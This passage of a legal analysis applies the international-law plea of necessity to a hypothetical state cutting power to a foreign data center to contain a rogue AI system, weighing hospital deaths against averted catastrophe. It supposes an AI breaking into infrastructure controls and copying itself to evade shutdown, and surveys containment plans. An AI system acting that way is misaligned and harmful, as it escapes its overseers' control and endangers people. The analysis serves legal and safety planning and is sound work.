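Sloane supports the first step by citing the international lawyer David Caron, who warned that the Articles look so much like a treaty that judges may be tempted to apply them word for word, when they should treat them as evidence of a rule. State H could reply that the Commentary is not a treaty either.

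The second step is weaker than it looks, because the requirement that State A's interest "must outweigh" the others may be necessary without being sufficient. State H could accept paragraph 17 in full and still argue that State A must both outweigh the competing interests and avoid seriously impairing any of them. However, the phrase "in other words" suggests that the Commission was explaining one condition and not adding another.

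The drafting history is State A's best evidence. Under Roberto Ago's 1980 proposal, which Manton quotes, a state could plead necessity only if its act did not sacrifice an interest of the other state "comparable or superior" to the one protected. The Commission's drafting committee replaced this with the words about serious impairment. The committee's chairman, Stephan Verosta, told the Commission that the change was for clarity and precision, and that the text still "implied a comparison between the two interests involved". According to Sloane, James Crawford used similar language in 1999, describing the usual exercise as a balance between the interests of the state pleading necessity and those of the complaining states.

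State H can answer that governments commented on the new wording they were shown, whatever the chairman believed it implied. This is a fair point, but it would be stronger if any government had said it preferred an absolute limit to a comparison.

Manton concludes that balancing is the better reading. Sloane agrees that balancing is implicit in the structure of Article 25, which he compares to the "choice of evils" defence in some national criminal laws. Unlike Manton, he thinks this makes the article more troubling.

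Ago thought weighing the interests would seldom be difficult. According to Manton, he gave three examples. Britain's coastline obviously mattered more than the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*. Russia's ban on seal hunting prevented an ecological disaster. In a dispute over a French company's concession in Venezuela, the risk of war between Venezuela and Colombia outweighed the company's interests. Manton adds Argentina's economic crisis, in which the population's hardship clearly outweighed foreign investors' losses.

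In all these cases the other side stood to lose property or money. The comparison is harder when lives are at stake on both sides. Manton quotes a German judge, Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, who wrote in a dissent about Argentina's debts that a state's basic duties to its citizens take precedence over paying creditors on time. She limited this to cases where "no equally essential interests were also at stake on the creditor side", and State H's patients do have an equally essential interest.

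### What the Court left open in 1997

The Commission supports paragraph 17 by citing paragraph 58 of the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*. According to its footnote, the Court affirmed "the need to take into account any countervailing interest" of the other state.

The Court had already rejected Hungary's plea on other grounds, so it wrote in paragraph 58 that it had "no need to consider" whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia.

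The Court therefore did not decide whether there had been a serious impairment, how to measure one, or whether a benefit to Hungary could have made up for it. At most, one can infer that the Court would have examined Czechoslovakia's interests if Hungary had met the other conditions. This inference doesn't show whether those interests are weighed or are a bar, since the Court would have to examine them in either case.

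Sloane complains that the two institutions' reasoning is circular. The Court relied on the Commission's draft to show that necessity was customary law, and the Commission then relied on the Court. The footnote is a small example of this circularity.

Each side could draw on other passages in the judgment. When the Court listed the customary conditions, it repeated the draft's words about serious impairment and did not mention weighing, which helps State H. In paragraph 57, however, it found that Hungary could have kept its promises without producing a case of *summum jus summa injuria*, the Latin maxim that the strictest law can be the greatest injustice. State A could argue that the plea of necessity exists to prevent such injustice, and that it would be unjust to let the people of a continent die to protect a server hall. State H would answer that its patients also suffered an injustice,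 since they had nothing to do with the danger.

### Norway's "lesser weight or urgency"

Norway has come closest to endorsing a comparison. Its national position, which Lahmann quotes, describes necessity as temporary non-compliance with "international obligations of lesser weight or urgency", a phrase taken almost word for word from the first paragraph of the Commentary on Article 25.

The weight of an obligation depends on what it protects at the time. The duty to leave a foreign server alone matters far more if 40 hospitals are using the server than if it is empty. State A would say that its duty to respect State H's territory weighs less than the survival of millions, but on that view of obligations, the comparison under Norway's phrase also includes the hospitals' patients.

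Norway wrote that a state must meet a number of conditions before it can plead necessity, and it did not say that weighing interests replaces the other conditions. It also did not consider what should happen if the equipment a state disrupts serves hospitals too.

Manton explains how urgency can matter separately from weight. Suppose a tsunami destroys one state's crops, and its government stops promised food deliveries to a second state. Feeding people is equally important in both countries, but only the first faces an immediate shortage. A shutdown differs because State A creates an emergency in State H by cutting the power. A patient there who needs treatment tonight then has a claim as urgent as anyone's in State A.

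### The price of each reading

On the literal reading, State A must either let the continent die or break the law. The best defense of this reading is that State A could still cut the power, accept that it had acted wrongfully and pay State H full reparation. It is reasonable to expect a government to pay for the harm it caused in saving a continent. With full reparation, the patients' families would receive more than if the plea had succeeded, because Article 27 leaves open only compensation for material loss.

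This reply understates the consequences of acting unlawfully. State A's own legal advisers might advise against proceeding. Countries with the technical access it needed might refuse to help, for fear of sharing responsibility. State H could lawfully take countermeasures afterwards. And if everyone hoped that State A would ignore the rule, governments might take the rule less seriously in ordinary cases. Manton describes necessity as a safety valve for this reason, since the law sometimes has to allow exceptions to keep its authority.

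On the balancing reading, a powerful state could rely on its own estimate of the danger and its own guess about the outage to decide that harm to several hundred foreign patients was acceptable. Schaller sees a high risk of abuse in any plea of necessity, because a state can invoke it against states that are not responsible for the danger.

The Belgian lawyer Charles de Visscher made this objection in 1916, two years after Germany invaded his country. Manton quotes him asking where, among equal and independent states, anyone would find a common standard for deciding whose interests must give way. Sloane develops the same point, arguing that national legal systems have a rough shared ranking of values, and legislatures and courts to enforce it, but international law has no reliable equivalent.

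Even national courts have sometimes refused to accept that saving more lives justifies killing. Sloane discusses *R v Dudley*, an English case of 1884 in which shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a companion to survive. The court held that necessity could not justify the killing, although it had arguably saved more lives than it took. State H would argue that its patients were in the victim's position. The comparison is imperfect, because the sailors needed their victim to die, whereas State A would want every patient to survive the outage. Sloane also notes that English and American law otherwise generally allows people to choose the lesser evil.

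Manton replies to these critics that international lawyers already make difficult comparisons, such as whether force used in self-defence is proportionate to the threat and whether countermeasures are proportionate to the injury. De Visscher's example would fail today because necessity cannot excuse an invasion. For close cases, Manton proposes requiring the acting state to show that its interest is *clearly* weightier and more urgent than the other state's. He cites the international lawyer Bin Cheng, who wrote that only a "great disparity" between the interests can justify overriding the one the law normally protects. Under this test, State A could not sacrifice 300 people in State H to save 400 of its own.

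Cheng also reasoned that because states are equal, their interests are equally important. A court should therefore give a patient in State H the same weight as a citizen of State A. Sloane reaches a similar position with a different argument, suggesting that lawyers should assess the trade-offs openly and ask what promotes human dignity and welfare, not what preserves states for their own sake.

Balancing better reflects what the Commission meant, but the literal reading is closer to its wording and to most of what governments have said since. No court has had to choose between them. If one did, balancing with Manton's stricter standard would be preferable, since a rule that makes it unlawful to rescue a continent is very hard to defend. But this argument depends on State A's interest outweighing the host state's by an enormous margin. When it is arguable whether State A's interest is greater,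 a court should find against State A on either reading.

### When the AI system threatens State H as well

State A has a further argument if the AI system would also have killed people in State H:

1. Without the shutdown, the system would have killed much of State H's population.
2. A court should measure impairment against what would have happened without the shutdown.
3. Measured in that way, the shutdown left State H's people better off.
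4. So State A protected State H's essential interests on balance and did not seriously impair them.

If this shared-peril argument works, it could satisfy even the literal reading. According to Manton, Ago made a similar point about the seals when he stressed that the disaster would have harmed the other states concerned as well as Russia.

The second step is plausible. Firefighters who break down a door do less damage than the fire would have, and the owner would not normally accuse them of ruining the house. State H could object that Article 25(1)(b) protects "*an* essential interest", in the singular, so saving its population does not cancel the harm to its hospitals. State A would reply that both interests are ultimately in the lives of the same people.

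That reply is convincing only if the catastrophe would have been nearly total. If the system was about to kill everyone in State H, the patients who died in the outage would have died anyway. But if it was about to kill one person in ten, most of those patients would have survived without the outage. State A would then have sacrificed some of State H's people to save a larger number of others, which may be justified, but only by the weighing that the literal reading excludes.

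State H might argue that it is entitled to judge its own risks. Governments often accept dangers on their people's behalf, for instance when they build nuclear power stations or let towns grow on flood plains. Consent is also a separate defence, and it would mean very little if State A could act without it by claiming that the shutdown was for State H's own good.

State A can answer that it was not acting only for State H's good. It still has to prove a grave and imminent peril to its own people or to the international community, and State H's right to take risks does not extend to them. This justifies State A in acting on its own account, but it does not show that State A may count in its favour a benefit that State H knowingly declined. If State H's parliament had seen all the evidence and voted to accept the danger, a court should be reluctant to treat the shutdown as a benefit to State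 H. State A would then have to rely on the benefit to the other people it had saved, and therefore on the balancing reading.

A host that disbelieves the danger is making a factual claim, which may be wrong, rather than accepting a risk. Since State A is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, it would be strange if State H were. If network records plainly traced the attack to Hall 1, State H's refusal to believe them should carry little weight.

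State H's disbelief can still be evidence against the claimed peril. If its capable experts examined the same records as State A and reached a different conclusion in good faith, a court might doubt that State A had clearly established the peril. If State H disagreed because State A had kept the records secret, State A would be largely to blame. In 1990, the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitrators required France, which had pleaded distress, to show that it had made a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent. It would be sensible to expect State A to make the same effort with State H, unless a warning would help the AI system escape.

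The outage is sure to harm some of State H's people, while the benefit to them depends on how likely the catastrophe was. If the catastrophe was unlikely, they could be worse off on balance even though the danger was real.

### The test for distress

State A cannot plead distress, but it is still useful to see how a court would weigh interests under Article 24. The Commission writes that the interests protected must "clearly outweigh" the others at stake, and that the plea fails if the act endangers more lives than it may save. Its examples are a military aircraft that makes an emergency landing with explosives on board, and a damaged nuclear submarine that may contaminate the port where it seeks refuge.

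Under this test, a court compares dangers to life, whatever the nationality of the people at risk. State H's failed card payments would matter only if they endangered someone's life, and the intrusion on its sovereignty would not matter at all. State A would lose if the dangers were comparable, but would win easily in the example of the continent.

This result gives State A an argument for balancing under Article 25 too. A ship's captain can rely on distress even when doing so creates a smaller danger to others, so it seems odd to deny a government the same latitude when it is trying to save millions. State H can reply that necessity needs tighter limits because distress covers only threats to life, whereas a state can plead necessity to protect its economy or its wetlands.

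### Proportionality in war

In an armed conflict, a party must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf, applies this rule to buildings that serve both military and civilian users.

An attacker first has to establish that the building is a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage. There was no public evidence that any armed force was using the data centers Iran hit. If no armed force was using them or was almost certain to do so, the strikes were unlawful even if the military advantage outweighed the harm.

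If a building qualifies as a military objective, lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts in the proportionality assessment. The United States and Israel do not count it when the building cannot be attacked in parts, because they then treat the whole building as a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many others would count it. On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as injuries to patients who lose critical medical services.

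Hall 2's hospital records would therefore matter in war as they do in peace, but Hall 3's card payments would matter much less. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who had trouble reaching their bank accounts. An attacker could ignore such trouble unless it led to physical consequences such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's function can count as harm in itself. Under Article 25, by contrast, the loss of a payment system could defeat State A's plea even if nobody was injured.

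| | Distress | Necessity, if balanced | Proportionality in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in favour of the act | Lives of the official and people in their care | An essential interest in grave and imminent peril | Concrete and direct military advantage |
| Counts against it | Any peril the act is likely to create | All competing interests | Expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage |
| The act is unjustified if | The new peril is comparable or greater | The interest protected does not outweigh the rest | The civilian harm is excessive |

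The military rule is the most permissive of the three, because harm makes an attack unlawful only if it is excessive. It applies when two sides are already fighting, but State H is not State A's enemy, and its campus does not become a military objective just because a dangerous program is running there. State H is closer to a neutral country. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armed forces increasingly depend on data centers in neutral states and that attacking them could widen a conflict.

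If State A were at war and its attack caused excessive civilian harm, it could not plead necessity under Article 25. The ICRC's *Necessity defence* explains that the law of war excludes that plea unless a particular rule provides for it.

One idea from the law of war does transfer well. According to Just Security, destroying one data center brings little advantage if the same data is available in others. Similarly, disabling Hall 1 achieves less if copies of the AI system are running elsewhere.

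### Who judges, and from what moment

State A makes the first judgement because nobody else can make it in time. If a court later reviews that judgement, Lahmann would allow State A some margin for error about the peril.

That margin is easier to justify when State A is judging a threat to its own power grid than when it is judging how much State H's hospitals matter. Its government may well be best placed to judge the first, but it has no special insight into the second. The Commission says the "reasonable assessment" must not be made merely from the acting state's point of view, so a court should decide for itself how much weight State H's losses deserve.

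A court would also know how events turned out, which could distort its judgement. Paddeu and Waibel (2022), in *Necessity 20 Years On*, argue that investment tribunals have shown hindsight bias in judging pleas of necessity, when they should have judged from the state's position at the time. They add that the standard of proof for a grave and imminent peril is impossible to meet in many cases of risk and uncertainty. Lahmann agrees that hindsight is a problem in cyber emergencies, where governments must act quickly and with little information.

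Manton is stricter about whether the state that acted had other options. In 2010 the committee that annulled the Enron award asked whether a tribunal should decide this with hindsight or on the information reasonably available at the time. Manton thinks tribunals are right to use everything they know by the time of the hearing. The state that suffered the breach is usually innocent, and he sees no reason for it to bear the loss from another government's mistake.

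No court has said when the two sides' interests should be assessed, but both ought to be assessed as of the time of the act, as the peril is. If a judge weighed the deaths State A reasonably expected to prevent against the deaths that actually occurred in State H, the result would depend partly on luck.

Hindsight is especially misleading after a successful shutdown. A judge might give more weight to the patients who died, because State H can name them, than to the unidentifiable people who would have died if the AI system had kept running. The opposite error is also possible, because a government that has frightened the public with talk of catastrophe can claim any period without one as proof that it succeeded.

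Suppose State A had good evidence that the system in Hall 1 was dangerous, but the system was harmless. If the plea is judged on the evidence available at the time, it could succeed even though State H's patients died and there was no danger to avert. On Manton's approach, State A might be responsible if hindsight showed that it could have dealt with the supposed danger lawfully. It may be fairer to accept the plea and require State A to pay compensation, although the Commission does not specify when a state owes it, as Paddeu points out in *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*.

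State A can make a later review easier by preparing before any emergency. Lahmann recommends a written plan that moves from defensive steps at home to more intrusive ones abroad, with a risk assessment for each, and that normally includes notifying the state where the danger originates. He would give a government that openly followed such a plan the benefit of the doubt, even if it later turned out that a milder measure would have worked. For a data center, the assessment should include an estimate of the harm to the host's patients and payment systems, dated before State A disabled the center. Without one, State A would struggle to persuade a court that it had weighed State H's interests at all.

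## The test applied to four shutdowns

The four cases below each involve a different shutdown of the invented campus. Each case covers the conditions of Article 25 in the same order: State A's interest, the peril, State H's interests, how badly the shutdown impairs them, and third states. It then gives the result on the literal and the balancing readings.

The figures are invented too. An AI catastrophe would kill 1 million people across several states, 100,000 of them in State A and none in State H. Switching off the whole campus for 72 hours would kill 100 hospital patients in State H. No real government would have numbers this tidy, but they make it possible to compare the two sides by expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability:

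expected deaths averted = deaths in the catastrophe × fall in its probability

| Case | What State A switches off | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths averted | Deaths in State H | Literal reading | Balancing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall 1 only | Falls from 5% to 3% | 20,000 | None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 2 | Whole campus | Falls from 5% to 3% | 20,000 | 100 | Fails | Probably succeeds |
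| 3 | Whole campus, with permanent loss of Hall 2's records | Falls from 5% to 3% | 20,000 | 100, and more later | Fails | Depends on whether State A could have avoided the loss |
| 4 | Whole campus | Falls from a disputed 0.1% to zero | 1,000 | 100 | Fails | Probably fails |

These results assume that a court would treat a well-evidenced 5% chance of disaster within a week as a peril. Under the strict view that a disaster is merely contingent if it will probably not happen, State A would lose all four cases.

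### Case 1: Hall 1 alone

In Case 1, Hall 1 has its own power supply, and State A can switch it off remotely without affecting the other two. State A wants to keep 100,000 of its own people alive, which is an essential interest on any definition. The other 900,000 deaths would concern the international community as a whole.

Network records show the system breaking into water and power controls in several countries, and State H's own engineers agree there is a 5% chance it will cause the catastrophe within a week. The shutdown lowers that chance only to 3%, because the system may already have copied itself elsewhere.

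The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington that its writer took part in. The players responded to a rogue AI system by unplugging its servers around the world, but they lost because locking everything down took a few months, and by then a copy was hiding on a few computers. The exercise illustrates why State A should not claim that cutting the power removes the whole danger, although a defeat in a game does not show how likely this outcome is.

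State H loses three days of a training run and an advantage over its rivals, but neither loss impairs an essential interest. State A has intruded on State H's sovereignty, but a brief intrusion alone is not a serious impairment. State T's backup land registry stays online in Hall 3.

The plea therefore succeeds on either reading. The shutdown seriously impairs no essential interest, and 20,000 expected deaths easily outweigh a delayed product.

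State A's plea would fail if State H had been about to switch off the hall itself. When the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea over the Danube dams, it noted that the two governments were already in talks that could have changed the plans and extended some deadlines, so Hungary did not need to abandon the works. If State H had credibly promised to cut the power by midnight and the danger was still days away, State A had a lawful alternative, and its plea would fail even if its shutdown had hurt nobody.

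### Case 2: the whole campus for 72 hours

Suppose instead that all three halls share one power feed, so State A can stop the AI system only by switching off the whole campus. State A's interest and the peril are the same as in Case 1. State H accepts the evidence, so a court would not have to choose between experts, but accepting that the risk is 5% does not amount to consenting to a shutdown.

State H's essential interests are its people's medical care, benefits and means of payment. A hundred deaths make the impairment of medical care serious, even without the failed card payments. State T loses its spare copy of the land registry for three days, but its main servers keep running, so it suffers no serious harm.

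On the literal reading, the plea fails because patients die, even though the shutdown averts 20,000 expected deaths. The balancing reading weighs those deaths against each other, and State A averts 200 expected deaths for every patient who dies. That is probably the "great disparity" between interests that the international lawyer Bin Cheng would require.

Such a shutdown would usually achieve nothing, which the ratio does not show. In 100 cases exactly like this one, there would be no catastrophe to prevent in 95, the shutdown would fail to prevent it in three, and it would save a million people in each of the other two. State A therefore faces a 98% chance of causing 100 deaths without preventing a catastrophe. Afterwards, nobody could tell the two rescues from the 95 false alarms, because no catastrophe would follow in any of them. A court that judges State A on the evidence it had at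 the time should accept this, but it would be hard to explain to the patients' families.

The estimate of 20,000 also depends on what State A does during the 72 hours. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralizing it. Containment stops the system from operating freely, for example by denying it power, while neutralization removes the threat so that people can safely lift the containment. If State A restores the power without neutralizing the system, Gruetzemacher expects the danger to return to nearly its earlier level. State A would then have averted only the deaths the system might have caused during those three days, which could be far fewer than 20,000.

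The result also depends on whose deaths a court counts. If it counted only deaths among State A's own people, the expected deaths averted would fall to 2,000, or 20 for each patient. The balance would still favor State A, but by a smaller margin.

If some of the million potential victims lived in State H, the shutdown would also protect State H's population. If more than 5,000 of them lived there, a two-point fall in the risk would, on average, save more of State H's people than the outage killed. This would strengthen State A's argument on the balancing reading, but the argument would still fail on the literal one.

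A working second site would reverse the result on the literal reading. If the services in Hall 2 and Hall 3 switched to it within a few minutes and nobody died, State H would have suffered little more than an inconvenience.

If Hall 1 had its own circuit breaker, the plea would fail on both readings, because switching off the whole campus would not be the only way to stop the system. State A could not excuse itself by saying that the breaker was harder to reach. The International Court of Justice suggested that Hungary could have protected Budapest's drinking water by regularly tipping gravel into the river below the dam, or by treating river water. Treatment would clearly have cost more, but the Court said that this was not decisive. State A should therefore have used Hall 1's breaker if reaching it would have taken another day's work and a few million dollars, and the system was unlikely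 to act that day.

### Case 3: records that never come back

In Case 3, the power cut corrupts the databases in Hall 2 and their backups. State H permanently loses its benefit records and the records of 40 hospitals. State A's interest and the peril are the same as in Case 2.

State H also relies on the same interests as before, but the impairment now lasts long after the emergency. Doctors have to reconstruct records of allergies, doses and cancer histories by asking patients, some of whom will not remember. People claiming benefits have to prove again what they earned and paid in.

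State T's backup in Hall 3 survives. If the power cut had erased it too, State T could rely on Austria's view of data embassies, and State A might need a separate defence against State T.

The plea clearly fails on the literal reading, and would fail even if no patient had died during the 72 hours.

The balancing reading is harder to apply, because expected harm includes only what someone has quantified. Even if missing records led to another 900 deaths over the next ten years, State A would still avert 20 expected deaths for each one it caused. But that ratio leaves out a 70-year-old woman who can no longer prove 30 years of pension contributions. There is no agreed rate for converting her lost pension into a fraction of a death, so a court would have to judge its importance in some other way.

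On the balancing reading, the result should depend on whether State A could have avoided erasing the hospital records. The plea of necessity never covers more than the emergency strictly requires, and erasing the records did nothing to stop the AI system. If a ten-minute delay would have let the databases finish saving without giving the system time to escape, the plea should not cover the loss of the records, even if it excuses the outage. If the loss was unavoidable, the margin of 20 to one might still be enough, though a court would have good reason to hesitate over harm that could continue for decades.

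In Case 3, permanently destroying the records would also make it easier for State H to argue that the shutdown was a use of force. If it was, State A might not be able to plead necessity at all.

If another site held an intact copy of the records, this would be Case 2 again. The outage would still have killed 100 patients, but State H could restore its files.

Even if its plea succeeds, State A might owe large compensation. Hungary expressly acknowledged before the International Court of Justice that necessity would not free it from its duty to compensate its treaty partner. Compensation could pay for thousands of clerks to re-enter data from paper files, where those exist, but it could not recover a scan that the hospital had stored only in Hall 2.

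### Case 4: a disputed chance of one in a thousand

In Case 4, State A has no network records. Its AI safety institute has tested similar models and estimates a 0.1% chance that the system in Hall 1 will cause the catastrophe within a week. State H's equally competent institute estimates 0.001%. Both agree that switching off the campus would remove whatever danger there is.

State A is protecting the same essential interest as before, but it has trouble proving the peril. Hungary had asked for new scientific studies because it was unsure what the dams would do, and the International Court of Justice held that such uncertainty could not by itself establish a peril. State A's 0.1% estimate likewise mostly reflects how unsure the institute is about a system it has never examined. A court could well find that State A feared a peril but had not established one.

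State A's 0.1% estimate is low, and it also lacks good evidence. If 1,000 identical systems had run elsewhere and exactly one had tried to cause a catastrophe, State A would have that evidence. A court might still consider the danger too remote, but it could not dismiss the estimate as a guess.

State H's interests, the impairment and the effect on State T are the same as in Case 2. The plea fails on the literal reading because State A has not established the peril and because the outage seriously impaired medical care.

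On the balancing reading, the comparison favours State A, because the shutdown averts 1,000 expected deaths and causes 100 among patients. But State A must prove the peril before a court compares the interests, so the plea probably fails anyway. The comparison also depends on whose deaths count and whose estimate is used. If only State A's own people count, the shutdown averts 100 expected deaths, as many as it causes. On State H's estimate, it averts only ten, even if everyone counts.

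A court that combined the two estimates would run into a stranger problem. Suppose it thought there was only a 10% chance that State A's institute was right and a 90% chance that State H's was:

(0.1 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 10) = 109 expected deaths averted

The balance would slightly favor State A even though the court was 90% sure that State A's experts were wrong, because their estimate is 100 times the lower one and so dominates the average. A government looking for a pretext would only need to find a sufficiently alarmed expert and persuade the court that the expert had a small chance of being right. This is a strong reason to require proof of the peril first.

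If investigators traced an attack on State A's power grid to Hall 1 and State H's experts then agreed on a 5% risk, State A's plea would probably succeed on the balancing reading, as in Case 2. It would still fail on the literal reading, because the same 100 patients would die.

### The break-even point, and why no court has to use it

With 1 million lives at risk and 100 patients certain to die, expected deaths are equal on both sides when:

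fall in probability = 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points

A shutdown that lowers the risk by more than one chance in 10,000 therefore prevents more expected deaths than it causes. The reduction is 200 times that threshold in Case 2 and ten times that threshold in Case 4.

If a court required State A's interest to be clearly weightier, it could require State A to avert *k* expected deaths for each death it causes. The required fall in probability is then *k* × 0.01 percentage points. If *k* is 20, State A needs a fall of 0.2 points, which it achieves in Case 2 but not in Case 4. The break-even point also depends on the harm to State H. If the outage killed 1,000 patients, the break-even point would rise to 0.1 points, and State A would only break even in Case 4.

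Neither Article 25 nor its Commentary requires a court to do this calculation. The article refers to a peril, an essential interest and a serious impairment, but does not mention weighting any of them by probability. The Commentary calls for a "reasonable assessment" of the competing interests, which could include the calculation. State A must also satisfy every condition separately, so a very large number of expected deaths averted cannot make up for weak proof of the peril.

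A court may also give more weight to 100 nearly certain deaths than to 100 statistical ones. State A would be choosing to put identifiable patients at risk, whereas the people it hopes to save may never have been in danger. Critics would answer that the potential victims of the catastrophe are just as real, even though nobody can name them. Ethicists have long disagreed about this, and Article 25 does not resolve it.

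The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, has a "choice of evils" defence for people who believe they must break the law to avoid a greater harm. But as *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains, the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was the lesser one. State A could likewise submit its calculation as evidence, but the court could reject the figures or give more weight to something they left out.

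The arithmetic is still worth doing because it can show that a shutdown would do more harm than good. Suppose State A has excellent proof of a 5% risk, but the system has already spread so widely that switching off the campus would lower the risk only to 4.995%. The peril is as grave as in Case 2, but the shutdown would avert 50 expected deaths and kill 100 patients. State A should lose that case on the balancing reading. A sensible court would therefore require State A to exceed the break-even point, and also to prove the peril and show that it had no other way to act.

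### Response plans that accept collateral damage

Some researchers have begun to plan how governments might stop an AI system that had escaped human control, and their plans accept that innocent people may suffer. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes, according to how severe the incident is:

- **Class 0** covers targeted measures that disrupt no more than a single facility.
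- **Class 1** covers wider restrictions, such as shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of a network.
- **Class 2** covers emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power. At this level, decision-makers accept catastrophic collateral damage in order to prevent an existential outcome.

Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for cases in which the threat exceeds the catastrophic harm that the shutdown itself would almost certainly cause, and would also require extremely high-confidence verification and approval at the highest political level. This resembles the balancing reading but adds a rule that more destructive measures require stronger proof. Article 25 contains no such rule, but a court could reasonably adopt one and, for example, demand better evidence from State A in Case 3 than in Case 1.

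The classes are an awkward guide to the harm a shutdown would cause, because they depend largely on how much infrastructure the shutdown affects. State A's campus is a single facility, so switching it off might fall into Class 0, the mildest class, even though 100 patients would die. Arguably, a campus holding the records of 40 hospitals is critical infrastructure and belongs in Class 1. Either way, a government using such a plan would have to find out what runs inside the buildings as well as how many there are.

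Gruetzemacher also does not address the geopolitics of containment, despite acknowledging that stopping a deeply embedded system will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other countries' sovereignty. A government could therefore follow the plan closely and still have no answer to State H's complaint.

Vermeer is similarly general about the most extreme option, a series of nuclear detonations in space, saying "the benefit must be worth the enormous cost". Vermeer also offers a practical test, whether the measure would do more damage to the AI system's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to keep fighting it. The same test could apply to a data center. If hospitals and banks in State H needed the campus to respond to the emergency, switching it off might weaken the people State A was counting on for help.

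Officials may not know enough to make such judgements. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercise about rogue AI agents wanted to shut down particular systems and doubted whether a wide-scale shutdown was feasible. They expected their emergency measures to have significant social and economic side effects but did not know what those would be, and they asked for more analysis. If State A switched off the campus without knowing about the 40 hospitals, it would be in the same position and could not plausibly claim to have weighed State H's interests.

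Gruetzemacher recommends investing in backup systems and supplies before any emergency, partly because leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. Similarly, a second site for the services in Hall 2 and Hall 3 would protect State H's patients and make it easier for State A to legally justify switching off the campus. State H might not welcome the latter effect, but the risk of fire alone would give it the same reason to build the site.
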